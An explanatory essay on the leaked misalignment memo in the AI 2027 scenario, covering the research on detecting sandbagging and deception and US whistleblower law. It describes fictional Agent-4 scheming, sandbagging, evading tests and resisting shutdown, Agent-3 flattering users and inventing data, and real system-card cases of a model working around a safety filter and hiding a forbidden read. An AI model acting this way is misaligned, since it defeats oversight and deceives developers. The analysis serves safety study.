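# The leaked misalignment memo in the AI 2027 scenario and why public outrage fails to stop the AI

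## The scenario up to the leak

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. In the October 2027 chapter, a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo from OpenBrain, the fictional company that leads the field in the United States. In the memo, OpenBrain researchers argue that Agent-4, an AI the company has kept secret, may be working against the company. The leak causes outrage in the United States and abroad, but in one of the story's two endings OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

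The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's founder and the scenario's lead author, had worked at OpenAI. His co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the job limited what Kokotajlo could say publicly about the future of AI, and that he broke with the company in mid-2024. The other authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the computing and security forecasts. Lifland says in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that Alexander spent the least time on the project and rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the scenario period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped that draft and started over. They drew on about 25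 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

### A forecast whose dates have moved

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors meant AI 2027 as a prediction. They write in the introduction that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation", and add in a footnote that they hope what it depicts does not happen.

It is hard to tell how likely the AI 2027 team thought the scenario was. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, told the AXRP podcast that they tried to write what they considered most likely on the big points, such as when superhuman AI arrives, whether it is misaligned, and how far the government gets involved. They then had to fill in details, most of which are individually improbable. He also explained why they couldn't just pick the most likely event for each month. Suppose a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening every month. A story that always takes the most likely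 option will never include one, although the chance of at least one in the thirty months from publication to the leak is about 60% if the months are independent.

The leak of a memo to a newspaper in October 2027 is plainly one of the scenario's details. The secrecy that makes such a leak newsworthy is closer to the core of the forecast. One takeaway in AI 2027's own summary is that the public will probably not know what the best AIs can do as superintelligence approaches.

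When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI even odds of having arrived, were later because a long tail of late dates pulled them past the mode. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts the April 2025 medians at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 they had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

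The forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger shift came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Agent-4 is about this capable. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave only a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The November update also puts the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

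Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically has, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which would put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Their conclusion depends heavily on this one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues also say they posted the update in a hurry and may have made modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but kept his estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

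### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain is a fictional company that stands in for whichever American AI company is ahead, so that AI 2027 can avoid singling out a real one. Its American competitors are three to nine months behind. DeepCent is the fictional counterpart for China. OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that are good at AI research and use each one to build the next. AI 2027 measures the resulting speedup with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

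Agent-1, which OpenBrain develops in late 2025, gives the company an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, and its best company is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership begins to merge the country's AI research into a single effort under DeepCent, and its intelligence services prepare to steal an OpenBrain model.

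By January 2027, the AI model Agent-2 has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic work. The safety team finds that it might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped from the company, though nobody knows whether it would try to. OpenBrain decides not to release it. In February the company shows Agent-2 to the US government, and shortly afterwards China steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, but they do little damage. From then on the race is close, and officials and executives treat that as the most important fact about their situation. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

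Agent-3 follows in March. It codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once. By June most people at the company can no longer contribute usefully to the research. By August DeepCent is two months behind, working with the stolen Agent-2 and less than half of OpenBrain's computing power.

In September, OpenBrain creates Agent-4. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. The computing power needed for experiments still limits how fast the copies can work, but OpenBrain now makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week.

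### The silo

Very few people know any of this as it happens. When OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027, knowledge of the model's capabilities stays inside what AI 2027 calls a silo. According to a footnote, the silo contains 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 government officials, plus several Chinese spies. Of the OpenBrain people, 140 work on making the AIs more capable, 25 on security, monitoring and control, and 15 on the company's preparedness policies. Another 10 are executives, and the remaining 10 are the alignment team, whose job is to make the AIs pursue the goals their developers intend. The officials come from the White House (15), the Departments of Defense and Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA (10 each), and the US AI Safety Institute (5).

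By August, the mood inside the government silo resembles that of the worst of the Cold War. A small group of officials draws up plans in case an AI "goes rogue", which they consider unlikely, and agrees with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters. The President asks whether the AIs are entirely on America's side. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient.

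### Misaligned, and then scheming

OpenBrain can't give that assurance. It trains each model to absorb the Spec, a document that sets out the goals and rules its AIs should follow, but it can't look inside the finished network to check whether the training worked. Researchers have to watch the AI's behaviour and guess at the causes. An AI that has adopted the Spec's goals and rules as its own may behave in every test exactly like one that follows them only while doing so serves some other goal. An AI is misaligned if it has goals other than those its developers meant to instil.

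Agent-3 is misaligned in that it aims for what looks good to OpenBrain, which is often but not always what is good. It flatters its users, covers up failures, and uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make weak experimental results look better. Early on it sometimes invents data. Such incidents become less frequent with training, but the researchers would see the same drop if Agent-3 had only become better at lying. Agent-3 isn't plotting anything, though. AI 2027 compares it to a person who keeps his head down, does his job and never thinks hard about his long-term goals. Copies of Agent-3 make some attempt to align Agent-4 to the Spec, but fail for much the same reasons as the humans did.

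Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned: it understands that it wants something different from what OpenBrain wants, and it is willing to scheme to get it. In the authors' account this comes out of ordinary training. Most of that training rewards success at long, difficult tasks. Only a small part is about honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions the process cannot tell an honest claim from one that merely appears honest. What Agent-4 ends up with is a tangle of drives that amounts to continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. (The drive to avoid shutdown belongs to the copies as a collective. Individual copies stop and start all the time and don't mind.)

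Little of this shows day to day. Agent-4 mostly does the work OpenBrain gives it, since the humans would notice a drop in usefulness and train it away. It behaves well in tests because it can usually tell when it is being tested. It also doesn't try to escape, because as long as OpenBrain trusts it, it will get to design the next model, Agent-5, which it intends to align to itself instead of to the Spec.

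The authors are also least sure about this part of the scenario. Lifland told AXRP that they gave the specific goals they chose for the AI a probability of maybe 10% or 20%, and he and Kokotajlo allow that an AI like Agent-4 might well care about humans to some extent. This part also depends heavily on a technical assumption. From Agent-3 onwards, the models reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers passed from one step of thought to the next, which humans cannot read. Most current models do much of their reasoning in written words. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story should be more optimistic. OpenBrain's researchers have to argue from indirect signs largely because nobody can read Agent-4's thoughts.

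### Internal use and public release

The public learns of Agent-4's existence only through the leak, a month after the model first appears in the story. OpenBrain sells its best models up to Agent-1. From Agent-2 until the leak, it uses its best models only inside the company and releases weaker models, if any.

| Model | In use at OpenBrain from | Alignment | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | late 2025 | often tells researchers what they want to hear | early 2026 |
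| Agent-2 | January 2027 | mostly aligned | still none in May 2027 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | misaligned, not scheming | only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | adversarially misaligned | none by October 2027 |
| Agent-5 (race ending only) | November 2027 | aligned to Agent-4 | by mid-2028 |

In December 2027, before customers get access to Agent-5, the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to it directly.

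OpenBrain holds models back because it wants its computing power for research and is still getting large gains from further training. It also cites safety, which Kokotajlo and Lifland point out is ironic. Safety researchers had worried for years about AIs that could automate AI research, chiefly because a company might use them internally and lose track of what was going on. OpenBrain treats the same dangerous capability as a reason not to inform the public. In its agreement with Britain's AI safety institute, the company had promised to share models before "deployment", but it defined deployment as external only, so the British government hears nothing about models that OpenBrain uses in-house.

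From July to October, people outside OpenBrain judge AI progress by Agent-3-mini. It is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, so some people in the technology industry announce that superintelligence is near. But Agent-3-mini is a cut-down version of a model that OpenBrain has already surpassed.

Withholding a model from customers protects against some things, such as a terrorist asking it for help with a biological weapon, but not against the model itself. Agent-4 gets all the power it needs for its plan from internal use. By September it has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations, runs the company's cybersecurity, and is doing the research that will produce its successor.

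After circulating its memo on the signs that Agent-4 is working against them, the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. Company leaders are interested but hesitate because DeepCent is two months behind. In October the memo leaks to the New York Times. Soon afterwards a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4 internally. They are not considering a public release. The story splits at this decision into a race ending and a slowdown ending. The leak comes before the split, so the memo, the newspaper story and the public reaction are part of both.

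## What the memo showed and what the newspaper printed

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3, whose job is to test Agent-4, notices several anomalies in September 2027 and reports them to OpenBrain's alignment researchers, who describe them in a memo. Agent-4 does some alignment work better when Agent-3 disturbs it, probes of its internal activity keep raising alarms, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models suggest that OpenBrain's other tests would miss a schemer. Any one of the anomalies could be ordinary AI strangeness, and the memo contains no confession or plan in Agent-4's own words, so the case against Agent-4 rests on the combined evidence. Researchers have tried versions of all three methods on real models, so there is some evidence about how reliable such a memo would be today.

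### Better work with noise added

Noise, meaning small random changes to the numbers inside a model, normally makes the model's work slightly worse. Agent-3 finds that noise makes copies of Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging takes effort, and noise may disrupt that effort before it damages the underlying skill. In the story, Agent-4 is indeed sandbagging on the small part of alignment research that it expects to either solve the problem or expose Agent-4.

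The innocent explanation is that noise sometimes helps for no interesting reason. Some prompts work better than others without a clear cause, and a tester who tries many noise levels on many tasks will see a few improvements by luck.

The test comes from real research with good early results. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), researchers told models to do badly on purpose and then added noise. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, adding noise once raised the score by more than it ever did when the same model was trying its best.

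Later results were much weaker. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black et al. (2025) added noise to two models that colleagues had trained to underperform. On average, the best score with noise was about 9% above the normal score on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and about 4% above it where they weren't. That difference shows up across many tasks, but it is too small and inconsistent to settle a single case. In a related test, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.5's internal representations of refusal and of being tested, and found no significant effect on its biology scores. When the company used the same technique in alignment tests, suppressing random features sometimes moved the scores about as much as suppressing the relevant ones.

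So OpenBrain would need to know how often noise improves the performance of an AI that has nothing to hide, and it has no honest copy of Agent-4 to test. *Propensities Please* (2026) points to another difficulty. Sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, and testers may not know what that ability is. They almost certainly don't know it for Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

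Taylor and colleagues had more success training a model on one correct worked answer, which brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The method also requires a correct answer, which OpenBrain doesn't have for unsolved problems in alignment.

### Alarms from the probes

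A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Researchers train it on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour until it can tell them apart, then run it on new activity. OpenBrain trained its probes on examples such as plotting against humans, planting backdoors in code and trying to persuade people to hand over power. AI 2027 compares them to EEG scans of a human brain, which is roughly apt because a probe can indicate that a topic like deception is active, but not what the model is thinking about it.

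The probes fire often on Agent-4. Some of these alarms have an innocent explanation, since alignment research requires thinking about deceptive AIs. But AI 2027 specifies that some also go off while Agent-4 is doing other things, and these are the ones that matter for the memo. The probes could also be wrong. They have produced false positives before, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm is false.

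Studies of real probes support this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that one well-known set of deception probes partly reacted to scenarios that were merely about deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that about 71% of the variation in performance came from the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception did better than a single universal detector.

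Even a correct alarm can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned a way around the filter. As it wrote, internal features associated with secrecy and evasion became active, although the text mentioned neither. OpenBrain's researchers see something very similar. But a second tool, which translates activations into sentences, indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

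In another session, an earlier version of the same model accidentally found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer and widened its error margin to avoid suspicion. Similar features fired, and this time the model's written reasoning confirmed what they suggested. Agent-4 doesn't write its reasoning down, so OpenBrain has to rely on the features alone.

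Probes got a lot better during 2026. In June, Cooney, Africa and Irving reported in *Did you lie?* (2026) that the available lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs". They tested four detectors on models instructed to lie and on 13 models they had trained to conceal something. On the trained models, the three detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had median accuracies between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. They also rechecked an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-positive rate. After they corrected a calibration error, it caught 73.2%.

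Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported in *Telling FIBS* probes that worked on most of the models that had caused trouble in June. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on coding agents, some of which were secretly pursuing a second task. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The strongest monitors that read the agents' actions reached 97.7% but used much more compute. The new probes also don't need readable reasoning, so they are about the best tool one could hope for against an AI like Agent-4.

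There are two reasons not to conclude that OpenBrain's problem is solved. Of the eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested for hidden goals, the probes did worst, at 63%, on one that a team had trained to underperform at maths, which is the behaviour closest to what the noise test picks up in Agent-4. (Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't really believe it has the goal. The score rose to 93% once it had an example of its own underperformance in front of it.)

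The other reason is that a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases and raise many false alarms. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifications at a 2% false-positive rate, and 18.9% at 1%. If one piece of work in a thousand were deceptive, and a probe caught 57% of those while flagging 2% of the rest, only about one alarm in 36 would be genuine.

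OpenBrain has more evidence than single alarms. If a probe normally fires on 2% of honest work but fires on 10% of Agent-4's, chance doesn't explain the difference. But the 2% comes from the honest work the researchers used for calibration, and Agent-4's work may differ from it. Taylor and colleagues describe a small version of this problem. Their testers grew suspicious of a harmless model because its readings were high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the model was compared with a larger and more varied sample.

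The same project has the closest real counterpart to the argument inside OpenBrain. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified one of the five models correctly. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. During the first round, the probes had given clearly raised readings on one of the sandbaggers across many tasks. The testers missed it because they had also seen the probes fire on harmless models and didn't trust them enough to act.

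### The test models

OpenBrain's researchers also build model organisms, which are models they deliberately make misaligned to see whether training removes the bad goals and whether tests reveal them. They get reasonably clear evidence that a scheming model would keep its goals through training and that they wouldn't be able to tell. Agent-4's good test record therefore offers little reassurance, because a scheming model would have one too, though these results aren't evidence that Agent-4 is scheming.

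The rival reading here is that a test model that has learned to misbehave on cue may be reacting to the cue without pursuing any goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to get something. A model may also be playing a role. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. If a model wasn't lying, a detector that found nothing didn't fail. The unconcerned staff at OpenBrain could use this to play down the experiments, but it also undermines any success a detector has had on such models, so I doubt it helps them much.

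Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming. Agent-4 is somewhat superhuman, especially at coding and AI research, and they don't know how much effort or expertise the leading company would put into looking. They are also unsure how much Agent-4 would have to do that people could notice, since it might be able to align its successor to itself with very little sabotage or lying. In the story, Agent-4 foresees a test like the noise test and prepares for it, and the memo and the leak happen only because it guesses wrong about the details.

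This also affects how to read reassuring reports about real models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging and no long-horizon strategic deception. That is some evidence that the model does neither, but its strength depends on how well the monitoring can detect them, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes methods for detecting sandbagging as underdeveloped.

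### What the evidence adds up to

The memo's central claim is that the anomalies are stronger evidence of misalignment together than separately. That depends on whether a single innocent cause could explain them all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an OpenBrain researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is scheming, or odds of 1 to 4. Three warning signals then arrive: the noise result, the probe alarms, and another oddity found by the red team, the staff who try to provoke bad behaviour. Each signal is three times as likely if Agent-4 is scheming as if it isn't. If the signals are independent, each one triples the odds, bringing them to 27 to 4, or a chance of about 87%.

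If all three signals reflect one common fault and always appear together, the second and third add nothing. The odds then triple only once, to 3 to 4, which is a chance of about 43%.

| Starting chance of scheming | Three independent signals | Two independent signals | One common fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 69% | 43% |
| 5% | 59% | 32% | 14% |

The test models give OpenBrain less reason to let Agent-4's good behaviour lower its starting estimate of the chance that Agent-4 is scheming. They aren't a signal of whether it is scheming, because they would behave the same way whether or not it was.

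A concerned researcher can point out that noise tests measure performance while probes read activations, so there is no obvious reason for both to be wrong. An unconcerned colleague can accept every measurement in the memo but reply that they all came through Agent-3, which tends to make weak results look impressive. Real evaluations have a similar weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of one of Anthropic's safety reports, objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The worry there is that a shared fault could hide a problem, whereas at OpenBrain it could also have produced false evidence of one.

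But a 43% chance of misalignment is still alarming for an AI that runs the company's cybersecurity and is about to design its own successor. To justify continuing, the unconcerned side needs either a much lower starting chance or a further argument. In AI 2027, they argue that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it surely can't do much harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching. Better detectors wouldn't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on the probes or how noisy they are. But it is the weaker half of their case, since Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors. They are right when they later call the evidence "inconclusive", but inconclusive evidence doesn't by itself make it safe to continue.

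### Four alarms on the front page

The New York Times runs the story under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". Besides the red flags from the memo, the article cites evaluations showing that Agent-4 has extreme bioweapons capabilities, is highly persuasive and could automate most white-collar jobs. AI 2027 does not say whether these evaluations were part of the memo or reached the newspaper separately.

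The headline goes further than the researchers do. They argue that Agent-4 may be working against the company and that OpenBrain should stop using it until they know whether it is. "Out of control" suggests an AI that has escaped or refuses orders, whereas Agent-4 is still in its datacenter and mostly doing its assigned work. OpenBrain could therefore deny the headline without addressing the researchers' argument. Yet the headline is closer to the truth than the company's assurances are, because in the story Agent-4 really is scheming. A reader who believed the Times would be roughly right but would have no good answer if asked for proof.

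Still, the newspaper story informs the public that Agent-4 exists and gives people who will never care about false-positive rates a reason to pay attention, neither of which the memo could do. The added warnings about Agent-4's capabilities rest on firmer evidence, since an AI's capabilities are easier to test than its goals. They are also relevant to the memo's argument, because a scheming AI is more dangerous if it is very persuasive and knows how to make biological weapons.

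The trouble is that the four alarms call for different remedies, and only one of them is clearly about internal use.

| Alarm in the Times | Main worry | Does withholding Agent-4 from the public help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons capability | a terrorist uses the model | yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Persuasion | someone uses it to manipulate people, or it manipulates its overseers | only against outside users |
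| Job automation | employers replace their staff | yes, for as long as it lasts |
| Signs of misalignment | Agent-4 pursues its own goals | no |

A reader who worries mainly about jobs or terrorism could reasonably conclude that OpenBrain should keep Agent-4 locked up, which it is already doing. The researchers instead want OpenBrain to go back to Agent-3 and build something more transparent. Their request addresses the last row of the table, where the evidence is weakest and hardest to explain.

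The capability results can also make officials want the AI more. If it is this good at persuasion and weapons design, people who fear China will want the United States to have it first, and DeepCent is two months behind. The memo alone gave officials a reason to doubt that Agent-4 was an American asset, but the front page also gives them three reasons to want such an asset.

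## Who could leak such a memo, and what would happen to them

AI 2027 spends one sentence on the leak and never identifies the whistleblower or describes what happens to them. The security measures it describes should have made the leak difficult, which raises the question of whether anyone at OpenBrain could have done it.

### Getting the memo out of OpenBrain

In May 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone working on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one in time. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their jobs or their access, and so do AI safety sympathisers, for fear that they might blow the whistle. With AIs doing most of the work, the company can spare them. In August the White House orders tighter limits on OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretaps its employees, which exposes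 the last Chinese spy.

By October, few people are left who could have written the memo. The silo has about ten experienced alignment researchers. In a footnote, AI 2027 also mentions many people who have spent years training and testing weaker systems but are new to aligning superhuman AI. An investigator would start with the ten. However, the researchers circulated the memo, and the safety team argued its case to company leaders in a series of meetings, so more people could have leaked it than written it.

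The leak still seems plausible. The May dismissals remove people for opinions they already hold, but the evidence against Agent-4 only appears in September and could alarm someone who passed every check. OpenBrain also can't get rid of everyone who worries about misalignment while it employs a team to look for it. The spy got past the clearances, and wiretaps caught him, but he had to keep reporting to Beijing for months. A leaker would probably be harder to catch, because they would need to reach a journalist only once, with a document short enough to photograph.

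Agent-4 is a bigger obstacle, and the scenario doesn't discuss how the memo gets past it. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has more to lose from the leak than anyone. Perhaps the leaker carried out a paper copy, or Agent-4 judged that blocking the memo would look worse than letting it out. Without some such explanation, the memo getting past Agent-4 is the least convincing part of the leak. Once the story is out, OpenBrain would presumably use Agent-4 to search its logs for the source.

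Material of this kind leaks from real AI companies. By early October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about new OpenAI architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This is only weak evidence that a memo would leak from OpenBrain, because its staff hold clearances and the government listens to their calls.

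### Telling an authority, telling the press, leaking secrets

US law treats the leaker differently depending on who receives the memo and whether the government has classified it. *Whistleblowing to an authority* means reporting a danger or wrongdoing to someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or a superior. *Whistleblowing to the press* means giving the information to journalists so that the public finds out. *Leaking classified material* means passing official secrets to anyone not authorised to have them, and it is a crime even if the leaker meant well.

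Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who go to an authority, and the protection is uneven. The United States has no single whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they are government employees. Private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous AI may not be illegal.

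OpenBrain's researchers would be somewhat better protected than most because their employer is a defence contractor. A separate statute bars such companies from punishing employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. It has exceptions for intelligence work, and a classified memo would have to go to someone cleared to read it. Even so, a researcher willing to tell Congress instead of the public might have had a lawful way to do it.

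A company employee who goes to the press usually has no such protection. OpenBrain could dismiss the leaker and sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. A 2016 law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers. Officials are slightly better protected. Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, was fired for telling a reporter that the government was cutting security on long flights. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Whistleblower Protection Act could cover him, since no statute specifically prohibited the disclosure. One of the officials in the silo might try the same argument if the memo were unclassified, though a separate law forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets.

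If the memo is classified, the main danger is the Espionage Act of 1917. It makes it a crime to give information about the national defence to someone not entitled to receive it, with up to ten years in prison for each count. The Act has no public-interest defence. A defendant can't win an acquittal by proving that the public needed to know, and judges have generally kept such arguments from juries. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, sent a news site a single classified report on Russian election hacking and in 2018 received a sentence of five years and three months. (Edward Snowden, whom prosecutors charged under the same Act in 2013, has stayed in Russia.)

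AI 2027 doesn't say whether the memo is classified. Under current rules, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had someone produce for it, so a company's research memo isn't automatically classified. The clearance requirement suggests that at least some of OpenBrain's work is classified. Prosecutors could charge someone under the Espionage Act for leaking an unclassified memo too, but they would have to show that the government had kept its contents closely guarded. Leaking the bioweapons evaluations in the Times story would be easier to prosecute. If the same person leaked both, that person might go to prison for the evaluations rather than the memo.

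### Kokotajlo's exit and the "Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo himself left OpenAI in April 2024 because, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him, he was "losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. To keep his vested equity, which Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, he would have had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms.

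OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, initially denied knowing about the exit agreements, but documents bearing his signature later surfaced. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports this from an affidavit by Todor Markov, another former researcher, that was part of a filing supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to employees.

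Two other OpenAI researchers had lost their jobs that spring, reportedly over alleged leaks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, told the press that several current OpenAI employees had signed anonymously because they feared retaliation (OODA Loop, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, 2024). The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

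The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The leak in AI 2027 is close to that last case, because OpenBrain's safety team had already asked the company to stop using Agent-4 and its leaders had hesitated. But nobody in the scenario seems to have tried Congress first, so someone who accepts the letter's principle could still argue that the leaker went to the Times too soon.

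### The laws as they stand in late 2026

California has since addressed part of the complaint through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and protects some AI company employees who report dangers that break no law. One of the "critical safety incidents" it defines is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The suspicions about Agent-4 in the memo match this definition almost exactly.

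Still, the protection is narrow. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a breach of the law itself, but only "covered employees" can report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. OpenBrain's alignment researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to read the memo might not. The legislature removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

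A covered employee can take such a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. FindLaw's list of recipients doesn't include the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the company has to update the whistleblower monthly and share reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenBrain's research moves so fast that much could change between quarterly reports.

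Another weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't require companies to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Legislators removed that requirement from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, and the state's emergency services office gets confidential summaries instead. California might receive an official warning about Agent-4 that the public never sees.

The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. It covers the development and use of AI as well as its deployment, so OpenBrain couldn't argue that Agent-4 is exempt because no customer has access to it. The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief, which the memo's inconclusive evidence would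 probably support. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back and double the lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

But the bill protects only "lawful" disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company. Like SB 53, it doesn't mention journalists, and it isn't law. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. The whistleblower bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

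Another federal proposal could displace California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a package of House AI bills would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to one sponsor's office. The draft package had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on AI staff would depend on the final wording.

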